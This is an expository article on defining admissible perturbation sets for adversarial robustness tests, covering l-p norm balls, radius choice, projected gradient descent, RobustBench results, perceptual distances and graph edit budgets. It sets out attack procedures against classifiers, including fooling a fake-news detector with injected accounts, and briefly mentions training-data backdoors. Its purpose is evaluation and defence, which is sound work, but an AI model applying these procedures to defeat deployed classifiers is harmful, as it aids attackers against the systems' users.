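# Choosing which perturbations to allow when testing robustness: norm limits for continuous features and edit budgets for graphs

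## Adversarial examples and the set of changes an attacker may make

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model answer wrongly. The alteration is usually slight, and a person would still answer correctly after seeing it. A robustness test measures how well a model withstands such alterations. The tester first has to choose which alterations to allow, and the result depends heavily on that choice, because the allowed set can be made large enough to defeat any useful model or small enough to defeat none.

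The term "adversarial example" comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign each one to a class they chose, while keeping every pixel in its valid range from 0 to 1. They succeeded on every sample they tried, with changes that were hard to see. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 found by the search brought accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%.

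*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how a faint change to an input can greatly change a model's output. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If every feature shifts by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of features. With 150,000 features, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the total rises by 10.5. The paper argues that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

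### Threat models

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. The goal may be to cause any error or a particular one. For example, the maker of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless. Knowledge ranges from full access to the model's parameters to only being able to submit inputs and see the outputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) advises testers to assume full knowledge, since a model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one. It recommends stating a threat model even in work with no security motive, because a claim of robustness could not be falsified without one.

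Attacks also differ in when they happen. An attacker can alter the input to a fixed model at test time, or alter the training data before the model learns from it, which is called poisoning. A defence against one may not help against the other. For example, Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that training a classifier to resist small input changes may do nothing about a backdoor planted in its training set. Most of what follows concerns test-time attacks.

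### The robust objective

The admissible set, written B(x), contains all the altered inputs from which the attacker may choose, given one clean input x. Let y be the true label of x, meaning the class that a competent judge, or the process that generated the data, would assign to it whatever the model's output. Let L be a loss, a number that grows as the model f does worse. The robust objective is then

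R(f) = average over (x, y) of { max over x′ in B(x) of L(f(x′), y) }

R is the highest loss that any permitted change can cause on each clean input, averaged over the data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, add an outer minimisation, so that training means choosing the parameters that make R smallest. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, 1 − R is the model's accuracy under the worst permitted change.

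The maximum is there because averages hide rare failures. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it immediately.

Enlarging B(x) can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, so a robustness figure means little unless B(x) is reported with it. The maximum is usually too hard to compute exactly, so testers run an attack, which searches B(x) for a member that the model misclassifies. They then report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attack. A better search might have found more errors, so robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst permitted change. A certificate is a proof that no member of B(x) changes a given prediction, so the share of inputs that are both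 correctly classified and certified is a lower bound.

### Measuring the size of a change

For numerical features, testers usually define B(x) by limiting the length of the change. If the clean input is (10, 20, 30) and the altered one is (13, 20, 26), the change is (3, 0, −4). Four measures of its length are in common use.

- The l-0 length counts the features that changed: 2.
- The l-1 length adds up the sizes of the changes: 3 + 0 + 4 = 7.
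- The l-2 length is ordinary straight-line distance: √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5.
- The l-infinity length is the largest single change: 4.

An l-p norm ball is the set of all inputs whose difference from the clean one has l-p length at most some radius, often written ε. With a radius of 5, the altered input above lies inside the l-2 and l-infinity balls and outside the l-1 ball. (The l-0 count is not strictly a norm, since doubling a change does not double it, but the name has stuck.)

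An l-infinity limit caps the change to each feature but lets the attacker change all of them at once. An l-0 limit caps the number of features changed but not the size of each change. An l-1 limit caps the total change, which the attacker may spread across many features or concentrate in one. Vorobeychik observes in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* that security researchers have tended to use l-1 or l-2 and vision researchers l-2 or l-infinity, and attributes the difference largely to convention, with little principled analysis of threats behind it.

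Testers can also combine limits. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) defines an admissible set for images by three conditions: every altered value stays between 0 and 1, each value changes by no more than its own cap, and the average absolute change over all values is at most 4/255. The paper defines this set separately from the rule its attack uses to distribute the allowed change across the image. This separation is worth copying because two attacks are comparable only if they search the same set.

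### Graphs

A graph is a collection of nodes together with edges that join pairs of them: accounts and the payments between them, say, or people and their friendships. In an undirected graph an edge has no direction. A node's degree is the number of edges that touch it. The adjacency matrix has one row and one column per node, with a 1 where an edge joins the two nodes and a 0 where none does. Take four accounts, with A linked to B and C, and C linked to D:

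| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Adding an edge between two nodes in an undirected graph flips two entries in the adjacency matrix, because the matrix records each edge twice. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) therefore counts each changed pair of nodes once when totaling an attacker's edits.

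A graph neural network classifies nodes, or whole graphs, by passing information along edges. In the type that Zügner and colleagues attacked, each layer replaces a node's features with a scaled sum of its own features and its neighbours', multiplies the result by learned weights and applies a simple non-linear function. If node A is linked to C, and C to D, two layers are enough for information from D to reach A. An attacker who controls only D can therefore affect the prediction for A without changing A itself. In the same way, a fraudster with a few hijacked accounts might change how a model classifies another account. An ordinary image classifier, by contrast, processes each image separately.

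Test-time and training-time attacks are also harder to separate on graphs. In many node-classification tasks, the model trains on a graph that already contains the nodes it will later label, so an attacker who edits that graph before training also edits the training data.

### Three tests for an admissible set

A norm and a radius, or a number of edges, describe a set. Whether it is a sensible set to test against is a separate matter, and there are three things to check:

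1. Every member is a possible input.
2. The attacker could produce every member.
3. Every member keeps the true label of the clean input.

These condense a framework from *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019). Under that framework, anyone designing an attack on real objects, such as programs, should state which transformations are available, which meaning must be preserved, what would look plausible to a human inspector, and which preprocessing the attack must withstand.

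For a changed input to be possible, each value must be within its allowed range, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 255 for an 8-bit pixel. The values must also be possible together. A record that gives someone's age as 12 and their years of employment as 20 is impossible, even though each value is allowed on its own. Pierazzi and colleagues stress that, for software, a list of features often cannot be turned back into a working program, so an attack on the list may not correspond to any program.

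The changes an attacker can make depend on their access and tools. Someone disguising a malicious program may be able to add harmless function calls but not remove the ones that do the harm. A test that allows changes nobody can make will report failures no attacker could cause, and one that leaves out easy changes will miss real attacks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes pirates who stream a pay-per-view boxing match and crop or re-film the picture to escape automatic detection. Viewers don't mind the altered versions, which fall outside any small norm ball around the original video.

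The requirement that an alteration leave the true label unchanged is the hardest to check and does the most damage when it fails. If an alteration moves the input into another class, a model that changes its prediction is correct, but the robust objective counts it as wrong and counts a model that keeps its old prediction as right. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) uses the term over-robustness for keeping the old prediction in such cases. The paper makes the requirement explicit with a reference classifier that stands for the truth. An altered graph counts as adversarial only if the model agreed with the reference on the clean graph, the reference classifier's prediction stays the same after the alteration, and the model's prediction changes.

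Nobody has a perfect reference for the correct label, so testers limit the size of the change and assume that small changes preserve the label. Szegedy and colleagues assumed this for images, which was reasonable at the tiny distances they used. In general, though, a size limit can exclude changes that preserve the label or allow changes that alter it. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel keeps the label and is barely noticeable, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images it is a large change in any l-p norm. In a graph, just two edits can remove every original link of a node with degree 2, and those links may be most of what determined its class. Gosch and colleagues found this to be a common problem with the budgets in ordinary use.

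Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Carlini and colleagues grant that norm-ball threat models are highly limited but defend them as a minimum, because a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, who have more freedom. This defence works well when the attacker can upload any image file. It is weaker when the ball contains changes the attacker cannot make, such as deleting a payment between two strangers, because a failure on those changes may never arise in use. The argument therefore depends on the ball passing the three tests.

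### Why 0/1 data needs a different kind of limit

If every feature is 0 or 1, as in an adjacency matrix, an attacker can change a feature only by flipping it, and each flip has size 1. After k flips, the perturbation has l-0 and l-1 lengths of k, an l-2 length of √k, and an l-infinity length of 1, however large k is. For a graph, k counts each flipped pair of nodes once.

| Flips | l-0 | l-1 | l-2 | l-infinity |
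|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

An l-infinity limit therefore forbids every change until the radius reaches 1, when it permits them all. The Cora-ML graph, a common test case, has 2,810 nodes and so 3,946,645 pairs of nodes. The attacker cannot change any of these pairs at radius 0.99, but at radius 1 can replace the graph with any other graph on the same nodes.

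The remaining measures all depend only on the number of flips. An l-1 radius of 9, an l-2 radius of 3 and an l-0 limit of 9 define the same set, which is everything within nine flips. An l-2 radius of 3.1 also defines this set, since 3.1 squared is 9.61 and the number of flips must be whole. The useful limits therefore reduce to an edit budget, the largest permitted number of discrete changes. A tester can refine the budget by counting additions and deletions separately, or by limiting the number of edits at each node as well as over the whole graph.

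Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, call l-1, l-2 and l-infinity balls unsuited to discrete data. This is clearly true of l-infinity balls. The l-1 and l-2 balls do define sensible sets of 0/1 inputs, but a guarantee designed for continuous data must also cover the fractional points inside the ball, which no actual input can occupy, so it may be weaker than necessary.

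The choice of which perturbations to allow depends more on the values the data can take than on how the data look. Scanned digits are nearly black and white, and Goodfellow and colleagues describe their pixels as essentially "ink" or "no ink". They could still use an l-infinity radius of 0.25, because the file format allows greys and people can easily read the greyed digits. If the format stored only 0 and 1, the same radius would not allow any pixel to change.

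Discrete data also make the search for an attack harder. The standard attacks on images, including projected gradient descent, compute how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each feature and adjust the features accordingly. This might move a missing edge from 0 to about 0.3, but edges in an unweighted graph can only be 0 or 1. Rounding does not solve this. Suppose the search raises ten missing edges to 0.3 each, for a total change of 3, within a budget of three edits. Rounding to the nearest whole number returns the original graph, while rounding up adds all ten edges and exceeds the budget. The slope at 0 may also be a poor guide to the loss at 1. The problem eases when edges carry weights, such as the amount of a payment. As Vorobeychik notes, the entries are then real numbers and the usual gradient methods apply.

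## Choosing a norm and a radius for continuous features

When features are real numbers, an attacker can change a value by any small amount, so a norm and a radius can describe a useful admissible set. Both are hard to interpret until the tester has decided what counts as one unit of each feature. A sensible order is to fix the units, set the valid range, pick the norm, and then pick the radius.

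### Units, scale and valid range

Suppose a loan model takes age in years and income in dollars. An l-2 ball of radius 5 lets the attacker overstate age by five years, which is a serious lie, or income by five dollars, which is negligible. The tester should first divide each feature by a scale chosen so that a change of 1 is about equally easy or plausible for every feature.

Many people divide by the standard deviation of the data, which suits training but is a doubtful choice here. Incomes vary enormously between people, yet a payslip records one person's income to the cent. If the worry is noise, the typical measurement error of each feature is a better scale. If the worry is an attacker, the cost of faking one unit is better. (Categories coded as columns of 0s and 1s need limits of their own.)

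Pixel values all share a unit, but papers scale them differently. Mądry and colleagues give a radius of 8 for the image dataset CIFAR-10, using a scale from 0 to 255. The same radius is 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1, and twice that on a scale from −1 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.1, but their preprocessing had given the data a standard deviation of about 0.5, so comparing that 0.1 with 8/255 requires undoing the preprocessing.

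The valid range of pixel values can cut off part of the norm ball. For example, a black pixel can only get lighter. An 8-bit file also limits pixels to whole grey levels. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes an attack that ignores the whole-level limit at first, rounds the finished image, and if necessary repairs the attack by changing one pixel value at a time. Rounding rarely mattered for a simple attack with a radius of 0.1, but it did for the paper's own attack, which made much smaller changes.

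Rounding cannot break an l-infinity limit of 8 grey levels, because the limit is a whole number of levels. But it can increase the l-2 length of a change to a CIFAR-10 image by as much as about 0.11. The usual l-2 radius for these images is 0.5, so the tester should measure the length again after rounding.

### Choosing the norm

The norm determines how the attacker will spread the change. Take a linear model with weights 3, −4 and 0, and an attacker who wants to raise its output with a radius of 1:

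| Limit | Best change | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (1, −1, 0) | 7 |
| l-2 | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 5 |
| l-1 | (0, −1, 0) | 4 |

Under an l-infinity limit, the attacker changes every useful feature by the maximum amount allowed. Under l-2, they change each feature in proportion to its weight. Under l-1, they change only the most influential feature until it reaches the end of its range. An l-0 limit lets them pick a few features and move each as far as its range allows, so without a valid range, an l-0 test doesn't limit the size of the changes.

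An l-infinity limit suits small errors in every feature, such as rounding, calibration drift, or the error of a thermometer guaranteed accurate to within half a degree. An l-2 limit suits a cap on total energy, such as interference from a radio transmitter of fixed power. An l-1 limit suits an attacker whose effort is proportional to the total amount of change. An l-0 limit suits an attacker who can change only a few features, for example by taking over a handful of sensors or covering a few pixels with a sticker.

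If no single description fits, testing several norms is worthwhile, because the attacks they produce differ more than the shapes of the balls suggest. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l-p perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) attacked ordinarily trained models under l-1 and l-infinity limits. Most of the l-1 ball's volume lay inside the l-infinity ball, yet no successful attack under either limit lay inside the other limit's ball.

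The same paper found that guarantees also transfer poorly from one norm to another. On two sets of small greyscale images, attacks found few l-2 errors in networks trained to be provably robust under l-infinity, but for more than 99% of the images, the proofs could not rule out such errors.

### Choosing the radius

The earliest argument for a particular radius was based on sensor precision. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that an 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range. If every value changes by less than that, the recorded image could be the same, so a classifier's answer should not change, at least where the classes are well separated. This argument doesn't rely on a theory of human vision or assume an attacker, but it justifies only a very small radius.

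Researchers exceeded this limit almost immediately. The same paper used a radius of 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues later used 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. *Is Certifying l-p Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) says that small balls were originally meant to keep changes invisible to humans, but Gilmer and colleagues observed in 2018 that recent work usually used changes large enough to see. This leaves the weaker requirement that a person would still give the same answer, which testers can check by showing people the altered images.

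A radius is too large if it lets an attacker change every pixel by half the range, because the attacker can then turn any picture into the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues use this to reject an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7. They argue that no classifier could be that accurate against the worst permitted change, so the attack used in that report must have been weak.

The largest safe radius also depends on the norm. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing every one by 0.25 gives an l-2 length of 7, and Goodfellow and colleagues say people read such digits without difficulty. Yet Mądry and colleagues found that an attack could confuse a person with changes of l-2 length 4.5. An attacker with an l-2 limit can concentrate the change on the strokes that identify the digit.

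A tester with a physical sensor can measure noise instead. They might photograph a still scene many times, compute each picture's distance from the average, and use a high percentile of those distances as the radius. On a CIFAR-10-sized image, independent noise with a standard deviation of one grey level has an l-2 length of about 0.22, and its largest single error is typically a little under four levels. A ball of that size is a pessimistic model of noise because it also contains coordinated changes that noise would almost never produce.

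When an attacker must pay to change features, the attacker's budget sets the radius. If changing feature i by one unit costs cᵢ and the attacker can spend B, the permitted changes δ are those that satisfy c₁|δ₁| + c₂|δ₂| + … ≤ B, which is an l-1 ball weighted by the costs. Cost estimates are usually rough, so it makes sense to test several values of B.

### What the usual CIFAR-10 radii allow

Most robustness tests on CIFAR-10 use an l-infinity radius of 8/255 or an l-2 radius of 0.5. Each image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). An attacker who changes every value by the full 8/255 reaches a corner of the l-infinity ball, where the perturbation has an l-2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. This is roughly three and a half times the usual l-2 radius.

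That makes the l-2 limit look stricter, but an attacker may also change a single value by the full 0.5, which is half the range and about 16 times 8/255.

| What the attacker does | l-infinity, 8/255 | l-2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes all 3,072 values equally | 8 levels each | 2.3 levels each |
| Changes one value as far as possible | 8 levels | 127.5 levels |
| Moves as many values as possible by 8 levels | 3,072 values | 254 values |

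Neither the l-2 ball of radius 0.5 nor the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 contains the other. With n features, an l-infinity ball of radius ε fits inside an l-2 ball of radius ε√n, and an l-2 ball of radius ε fits inside an l-infinity ball of the same radius. A guarantee over the l-2 ball therefore covers l-infinity changes only up to 2.3/255, and a guarantee over the l-infinity ball covers l-2 changes only up to 0.031.

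An l-2 radius also means different things for images of different sizes. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an l-2 change of 0.5 spread evenly moves each value by a third of a grey level, which is less than the file can record. An l-infinity radius allows the same change per value at any image size.

### Projected gradient descent

The most common way to search a norm ball is projected gradient descent. Despite the name, an attacker uses it to climb the loss:

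1. Start at a random point in the ball around the clean input.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each value rises.
3. Take a step of size α uphill. For l-infinity, add α to every value whose gradient is positive and subtract α from every value whose gradient is negative. For l-2, divide the gradient by its own length and move a distance α in that direction.
4. If the result has left the ball, project it back in.
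5. Clip every value to the valid range.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, then try again from other random starts. Count the input as broken if any attempt produces an error.

Mądry and colleagues write the l-infinity version as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and Π is the projection.

The l-infinity projection limits the change to each value separately. If a pixel was 100 in the clean image, the limit is 8 and the attack has reached 107, then a step of 2 gives 109 and the projection moves it back to 108. The l-2 projection limits the length of the whole change. If that length exceeds ε, the projection multiplies every part of the change by ε divided by the length. With ε = 2.5, the change (3, 0, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (1.5, 0, 2). Clipping to the valid range afterwards cannot break either limit, because it only moves values back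 towards the clean image.

Robust accuracy depends on the number of attack steps and starts, so it is hard to interpret when reported without the attack settings. Mądry and colleagues measured 56.1% accuracy on their CIFAR-10 model under a one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty. On MNIST at radius 0.3, accuracy was 93.2% after 40 steps from one start and 89.3% after 100 steps from each of 20 starts.

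Mądry and colleagues also ran the attack on individual images from 100,000 random starts each. The final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, so the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, lists the model's accuracy as 44.04% under AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks that includes two refined versions of projected gradient descent.

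The conjecture is less useful for defences that make gradients uninformative. For one defence on the leaderboard, AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 18.50%, and running a gradient-free attack with many more restarts helped lower it to 7.40%.

### Caps on each value with a shared total

Some attackers face two limits at once. Someone falsifying electricity readings, for example, may have to keep each reading plausible and the total discrepancy small. *Don't Waste the Noise* similarly caps the change to each pixel and limits the average change. The caps cluster around 12/255, with a standard deviation of 2/255, and the average change may not exceed 4/255, so the total change to a CIFAR-10 image is at most about 48. If every cap were exactly 12/255, an attacker who pushed a third of the values to their caps would have to leave the rest unchanged.

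The attack uses the same loop as before, but its projection has more steps. It clips each change to its cap, clips the image to the valid range, and then shrinks the changes to fit the l-1 limit. To shrink them, it subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets any negative result to zero. If the sizes are 5, 3 and 1 and the limit is 6, subtracting 1 gives 4, 2 and 0. Shrinking moves every value towards its clean value, so the caps and the valid range still hold.

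The paper then steers the attack towards pixels where the clean image's gradient is large. On ten combinations of defended model and dataset, the steered attack's success rate was 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points higher than that of other gradient attacks on the same set. It put 19% to 30% of its total change into the most sensitive tenth of the image, compared with about 11% for the others.

A tester who had run only the other attacks would have overstated robustness by the same margin on the images attacked, so an unusual perturbation set needs a search designed for it. But the caps in this experiment are random numbers, so the results are more informative about searching such a set than about any real attacker. In a real test, the caps should come from a sensor's tolerance or from whatever check the attacker has to pass.

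### The current standing on RobustBench

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under attack at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. It first measures accuracy with AutoAttack, then lowers a model's figure if someone finds a stronger attack.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, first place | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, second place | 93.60% | 73.10% |
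| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |

The first-placed model was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first. Bunzel's survey of the leaderboard, *VanillaBench* (July 2026), instead calls MeanSparse the most robust model, at 75.28%. That is its AutoAttack score, which RobustBench lowers to 73.10% because of an attack adapted to that defence, so which model ranks first depends on which attack one accepts.

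Robustness on this scale comes with lower accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared 96 of the 98 l-infinity models with undefended models of the same or a similar architecture and found that the defended models were on average 7.6 points less accurate. For the 20 models in the l-2 track at radius 0.5, the gap was 3.5 points. These gaps are approximate because about half of the comparisons across the whole survey used a related architecture when no figure existed for the exact one.

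Bunzel attributes the smaller l-2 gap to a weaker threat. The l-2 attacks may well be weaker, but the l-2 ball is not a subset of the l-infinity ball, and the models in the two tracks differ.

The convention is still in use. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) tests a fast training method at 8/255 with AutoAttack and reports 50.45% on CIFAR-10, 0.46 points ahead of the best published fast method. The margin is small, so it would help to know whether the order is the same at 6/255 or 10/255.

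### Curves instead of one radius, and several norms instead of one

A minimum-norm attack can answer that question. For each image, it looks for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than any error within a fixed radius, and records the length of that change. Robust accuracy at any radius is then the share of images whose recorded length exceeds that radius. If four images have lengths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1, robust accuracy is 100% at radius 0.1, 50% at 0.5 and 25% at 1. As with any attack, the resulting accuracies are upper bounds on the true values.

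A curve of accuracy against radius can show a drop that a single measurement would miss. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST model against changes of up to 0.3 and found that its accuracy fell sharply just beyond that radius.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built groups of minimum-norm attacks for l-0, l-1, l-2 and l-infinity and compared the resulting curves. Moving the radius away from the RobustBench value changed the rank of nearly every defence. On CIFAR-10 under l-2, 17 defences moved at least five places. On ImageNet under l-infinity, all ten models moved at least two. A leaderboard ranking at one radius is therefore weak evidence about which model to deploy at a different radius.

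They also tested whether producing the curves weakens the attack, using 13 defences that they had not used to build the groups. With 4,000 passes through the model per image, their l-2 group matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13. Their l-1 group did so on 8 with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000. Their l-infinity group did so on 10.

Scionis and colleagues rank defences without choosing a single radius. They find the highest robust accuracy that any model achieves at each radius, then score each model by its total shortfall from these maximums. This removes one arbitrary choice, but the total still gives weight to radii that may be irrelevant to the user or large enough to change the true label. A plot of each model's robust accuracy against radius is more useful to someone who knows roughly how much change to expect.

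Averaging the accuracy curves for several norms can overstate robustness to an attacker who may use any of them, because the attacker can choose whichever works on each image. Suppose a model keeps 70% accuracy under an l-infinity attack and 60% under an l-2 attack. The average is 65%, but the share of images that survive both attacks could be anywhere from 30%, if the attacks break entirely different images, to 60%, if the l-2 attack breaks every image that the l-infinity attack does. The tester has to record the results for each image to find the actual share.

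*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), an open-source testing tool, reports the worst case across l-1, l-2, l-infinity and other kinds of change. On leading CIFAR-10 models, the worst case was 23.5 points below the average. Talluri also describes an earlier benchmark by Dai and colleagues that covered 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack fell below random guessing.

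Testing defences against threats they were not trained for is open to a reasonable objection. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, criticises an earlier benchmark for doing this and for using excessively large changes. If a paper claims robustness only under l-infinity, a failure under l-1 does not refute the claim. The failure still matters to anyone thinking of using the model, because attackers are not limited to l-infinity changes. Multi-norm results are therefore better evidence about a deployment than about whether a defence works as claimed.

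### When a norm ball is the wrong set

A norm ball fits bounded sensor error, which changes each value by a limited amount. It also fits deliberate worst-case analysis and gives researchers a common set of perturbations for comparing defences. It fits badly when someone can rotate, crop or re-encode an image. A small rotation shifts every edge, so pixels near an edge may change from dark to light. A ball large enough to contain the rotated image would also contain many damaging changes that no rotation could produce.

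It is better to describe changes such as rotation and cropping by their own settings, for example every rotation of up to 10 degrees combined with every crop of up to 5% from each side. These changes have only a few settings, so a tester can often try a fine grid of them.

Other attackers have no clean input to alter. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how freely they can choose the input. Some must make changes that nobody could notice, and some need only preserve the content of a given input. Others build an input from scratch. It may have to look genuine or carry content such as an advertisement or a working virus, or there may be no conditions on it. For example, a spammer can design a new image advertisement, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show the camera anything.

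Their main objection is that the norm-ball game matches few of these attackers. Papers often motivate this game with an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, and that a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

They also tried some unsubtle attacks on the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, then the best available defence against perturbations within a norm ball. When they changed only the background pixels and left the digit clear, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image usually caused a misclassification within about six attempts.

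In the simplest attack they consider, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack easier. The first-placed RobustBench model has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, so it gets about one unaltered image in 16 wrong.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many of the inputs come from attackers. Gilmer and colleagues show how to calculate the break-even point, and the same method applies to the RobustBench figures. The top-ranked model makes fewer errors overall than the ordinarily trained model in the table once attackers using the 8/255 ball supply more than about 1.5% of the inputs. Compared with the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey, which has 99.5% clean accuracy, the threshold is about 7%, assuming that the attack always defeats the ordinary model.

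The usual reply is that precise rules make progress measurable. Carlini and colleagues argue that an exact limit on the attacker leads to measures of robustness that researchers can, in principle, compute, whereas nobody has a formula for "looks genuine". Gilmer and colleagues concede that quantifiable rules have helped follow-up research. The rise from 44% to almost 74% on RobustBench is real progress of this kind, since every model faced the same set of allowed perturbations.

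It is less clear whether that progress carries over to other attackers. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors intended the norm ball as a toy problem, hoping its solution would generalise. But the best solutions train directly on the norm-ball measure, and they did not seem to help against other threats. *RobustBench* is more hopeful. It calls robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, and cites work in which training for it improved robustness to unseen kinds of change. The criticism seems right about security claims but too harsh as a case against the benchmark. Scores at 8/255 are good evidence that one defence beats another at that radius, but anyone facing a different attacker still has to test against that attacker.

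### Learned perceptual distances

l-p distances match human vision poorly, so some researchers replace them with a distance learned from human judgements. The best-known is LPIPS, which passes the original and perturbed images through a neural network, compares the activity in each layer, and combines the differences using weights fitted to people's answers about which images look alike. The admissible set is every image within some LPIPS distance of the original. According to Ghildyal and Liu's *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), Laidlaw and colleagues proposed such a set and found that it nearly contained both ordinary norm-bounded attacks and attacks that bend the image slightly.

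LPIPS is itself a neural network, so it is also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Ghildyal and Liu took 12,227 sets of a reference image and two distorted copies, where everyone asked had picked the same copy as closer to the reference. They then altered that copy imperceptibly until the distance measure ranked it as farther. They changed each pixel by at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, or a little under 4 grey levels.

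| Distance | Agreed with people before the attack | Judgements flipped by projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain l-2 | 79.7% | 24% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet version | 92.4% | 78% |
| LPIPS, VGG version | 89.8% | 88% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% |

The flip rates cover only the cases in which the measure had agreed with people. LPIPS matched human judgement much better than plain l-2 on ordinary images but was much easier to fool on altered ones. DISTS, another learned distance, did well on both ordinary and altered images in this test, although changing a single pixel still flipped 67% of its judgements.

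A robustness test can miss invisible changes that produce a large LPIPS distance, because they fall outside the admissible set. The opposite error, a small distance for an obvious change, would admit images that have lost their true label, but the experiment did not look for it. Gilmer and colleagues had already noted that using the best available similarity measures is circular, because they rely on the same kind of network the test evaluates.

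Researchers have since made these distances harder to attack. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes R-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS trained on attacked images, and LipSim, which limits how fast its output can change as the image changes, so that its robustness can be proved. The paper adds a third approach that builds the distance from image models already trained to resist attack. Testers who use any of these distances should report the exact version and its weights along with the radius, because a different version defines a different admissible set.

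## Writing an edit budget for a graph

An edit budget such as "5% of the edges" does not specify which edits the attacker can make, which pairs of nodes they can target, or how many edits may fall on one node. The size of the budget also depends on the base of the percentage. On Cora, a common test graph, 5% of the edges is 263 edits, while 5% of the node pairs is more than 183,000.

### Which edits exist

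*Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018) surveys attacks on graphs. Most of these attacks add and delete edges, while others rewire edges or inject new nodes.

| Edit | What happens | Node pairs changed | Effect on degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | u and v gain an edge | 1 | u and v each gain one |
| Deletion | u and v lose their edge | 1 | u and v each lose one |
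| Rewiring | u–v becomes u–w | 2 | v loses one, w gains one |
| Edge swap | a–b and c–d become a–d and c–b | 4 | none |
| Node injection | a new node arrives with k edges | k | k existing nodes each gain one |

Which rows apply should depend on what the attacker can actually do. In a citation graph, nodes are papers and edges are citations. An attacker can't remove a reference from a published paper but can write a new paper that cites old ones. Node injection describes this attacker best, although tests on citation graphs usually allow adding and deleting citations between existing papers.

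In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021) set an edit budget for an attack on a Twitter fake-news detector. Each graph was a discussion, with accounts as nodes and replies or retweets as edges. The attacker could not change existing accounts but could create new ones, up to 5% of the number already there. Each new account could have no more edges than the average existing account. The attack reduced the detector's effectiveness by a third.

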